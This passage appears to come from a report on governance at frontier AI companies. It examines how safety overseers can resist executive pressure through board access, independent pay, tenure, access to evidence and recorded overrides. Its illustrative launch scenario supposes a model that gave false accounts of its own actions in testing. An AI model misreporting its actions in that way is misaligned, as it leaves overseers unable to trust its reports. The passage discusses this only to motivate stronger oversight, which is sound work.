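An overseer who can go straight to the board is more likely to be heard and to keep a veto in place, and gives the directors a second account of the risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that part-time directors rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. An engineer whose manager has threatened to fire them for raising a concern could also go to the auditors.

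American banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, though their directors' caution could explain this. The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is also limited. Schuett cites a survey of heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but this doesn't show that risk actually fell. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk.

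Taking an objection to the board is of little use if the board wants the release as much as the executives do. An outside body may be more willing to object, but its remit determines what it can object to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company follows its safety framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. A reviewer with only the first task would have to pass a company that faithfully follows weak rules. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

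Even a strong outside body may leave its most forceful powers unused. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Pay and evaluation set elsewhere

If someone outside the product team's hierarchy sets the overseer's pay, the overseer has less reason to play down a danger or to avoid objecting. The model by Landier and his co-authors also supports this.

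Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on whether that decision is approved. They would pay outside supervisors from a fund to which all participating AI companies contribute, so that no company could cut off its own supervisor's funding. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own budget and managers checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

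An overseer inside the company may still have a financial interest in the launch, since safety staff who own company shares gain from a successful product no matter who evaluates them. Changing the evaluator may also only change where the pressure comes from. Sean Griffith, a law professor whom Cohen cites, argues that the general counsel should evaluate compliance officers, but a general counsel's job is to defend the company.

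### Tenure protection

Tenure protection makes it safer for overseers to object and prevents an executive from reversing a veto by replacing the person who issued it. German courts have enforced such protection for data protection officers, but there is no good evidence that protected officers object more.

The length of an overseer's term matters because AI companies release models often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group with a one-year term would see about three releases before needing reappointment. A three-year term would cover about ten.

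Executives who can't dismiss an overseer can still weaken the role by cutting its staff or giving its work to someone else. An overseer with no engineers to run tests can do little more than ask others to run them.

### Access to information and staff

Access to evidence helps an overseer notice a danger and judge how serious it is. It also makes objections more persuasive.

Gomez and colleagues describe four kinds of information that auditors might see: organisation charts and policies; internal reports and system documents; interviews and incident records; and technical evidence such as logs, code and test results. Policies alone can mislead auditors. The credit bureau Equifax had written procedures for handling security incidents but did not patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017.

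More access also makes leaks more likely. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour an internal head of audit who can see the most sensitive material and bring in outside specialists. They note that when the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions, without inspecting much of the sensitive evidence.

The OpenAI incident shows that overseers need time to interpret what they see, as well as access to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. The published times could reveal that checking was falling behind, but they would not show that a model was safe. A company could also make its figures look better by starting the build clock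 late or defining the check narrowly.

### Recorded overrides

If executives must sign an override and give reasons, they have to respond to the objection and may later have to defend their answer. This makes them more likely to listen, and makes a stop more likely to remain in force when the case for overriding it is weak. The variant of Aghion and Tirole's model in which a superior loses something by reversing a subordinate's decision supports this conclusion.

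Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a record that the company would begin before acting on a decision. It would include:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision, and what they said
3. who made the decision
4. whether the company could still stop or undo it
5. what happened afterwards.

An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person who overrode a warning but not the person who gave it, so that a junior employee could object more safely. If serious harm followed, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Judging by results alone could make people too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients.

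This evidence is also indirect because Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on theory and older institutions and have not tested the record in an AI company. An executive could record a generic reason, or the company could add the objection after making the decision. The record would also have little effect if executives faced no consequences for ignoring a good warning.

An executive can avoid signing an override by persuading the overseer to withdraw the objection. The company should therefore record the overseer's first recommendation before the executives respond. Auditors could then count how many objections were withdrawn after the overseer met with the chief executive. Some withdrawals would be sensible, but repeated withdrawals before important launches would suggest pressure.

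Executives may also be able to decide without consulting the overseer. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework allowed its leaders to act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. To close that gap, the company would need to record any decision made without the group's advice as an override.

### One release under three arrangements

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in three weeks. In several long test sessions, the model gave false accounts of its own actions. The overseer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this fault will cause serious harm, and wants three more weeks of tests. The product head and the chief executive both put the chance at 40 per cent and worry about losing customers to a rival. After hearing them, the overseer weights their estimate and her own equally and arrives at 55 per cent.

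The table traces what the same overseer does in three different posts. The confidence she needs comes from the earlier illustrative figures.

| | Adviser who reports to the product head | Senior officer with a veto, whom the chief executive can dismiss | Board appointee whose consent the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to object | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| First response, at 70% | Sends a cautious memo | Vetoes the launch | Refuses consent |
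| After executives press her, at 55% | Leaves the memo as it is | Withdraws the veto | Still refuses |
| If test results arrive late | The launch goes ahead | The launch goes ahead unless she vetoes it on incomplete evidence | The launch waits |
| How executives can still launch on time | Ignore the memo | Persuade or replace her | Win over her or the board |

The adviser's product head thanks her for the memo but keeps the launch date. The memo may protect her from blame later. She could go to the chief executive, but that would mean bypassing the person who writes her evaluation.

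The senior officer stops the launch at first. The chief executive does not need to threaten her, because she knows he can dismiss her. He asks her to reconsider and explains what the delay would cost. His argument makes her less confident in her objection. Because a veto puts her job at risk, she needs more confidence than she now has to keep blocking the launch, so she approves it. The final record shows an approval with no override, so an outsider might conclude that she had no serious concerns.

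The board appointee is just as impressed by the chief executive's argument, but 55 per cent is still far above the 15 per cent she needs. Because the launch can't proceed without her, the product team has a reason to finish the tests early. The chief executive can appeal to the directors, who may override her if the rules allow it, but they would have to sign a statement of their reasons. The appointee might also agree to a limited release to a few hundred users while the tests continue.

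The board appointee may not hear about the false accounts because, unlike the adviser, she doesn't work beside the product team. If the company had both, the adviser could report concerns privately to the appointee.

### The costs of a strong veto

The board appointee will sometimes delay a harmless model. If she stops every release that she considers at least 15 per cent likely to be harmful, about 85 of every 100 stops at that threshold will be needless. This may be worthwhile if the harm would be far worse than the delay, and in the illustrative figures it is ten times worse. But an overseer who isn't affected by delays may ignore them, and her threshold would then fall to about 6 per cent.

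Penalties for missed dangers can also make overseers too cautious. Cohen describes a US Treasury office fining a chief compliance officer $1 million for failing to ensure that his company followed anti-money-laundering rules. An overseer who risks a fine by approving a model, and risks nothing by refusing, has a strong reason to refuse.

Sahoo and colleagues would limit needless stops by allowing vetoes only when a case meets a threshold set in advance, and by allowing appeals. A company could also make each stop expire after a few weeks unless the overseer presented new evidence. But an overseer might then be unable to stop a new kind of danger that the thresholds do not cover or that takes months to investigate.

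Stopping a release can be expensive even when it is justified. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months. But he argues that rushed releases are costly too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Bard's problem was unreliability, so the example gives a company less reason to delay a model that works well for customers but endangers other people.

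Competition makes delay harder to justify, because a company that waits while its rivals proceed loses customers and may not make the public any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies to start by publishing who can stop a release and who can override that decision, which does not itself delay releases. They would leave it to contracts and, eventually, laws to make decisions to stop a release binding. This makes it easier for one company to go first, but until those decisions are binding, its overseers could still be overruled every time.

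A strong overseer, like an independent compliance officer, may also hear less from colleagues. The company could partly compensate by requiring teams to share certain test results automatically, but the overseer would still depend on colleagues' trust to hear about doubts that nobody has written down.

An overseer can lose independence while keeping every formal power. Schuett cites critics of the three lines model who found that risk staff sometimes adopt the attitudes of the profit-seekers they work with. Outside reviewers can have the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron and signed its accounts before both firms collapsed. Pooled funding would remove one source of pressure, but reviewers might still hope for jobs at the companies they check. Banning them from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it could also deter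 some of the few people who understand the models.

Finally, the overseer may be wrong. Blocking a new model can even be more dangerous than releasing it if it would have replaced a model with worse faults. Letting the board override her is the most direct remedy, but directors who know less than she does may defer to her or believe the executives.

A company could instead give the veto to a committee, so that one person's mistake matters less. But each member may rely on the others to object. Schuett quotes a similar complaint from critics of the three lines model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A committee could reduce this risk by having each member record a separate judgement before the discussion, and by having the most junior member share theirs with everyone before the chair does.
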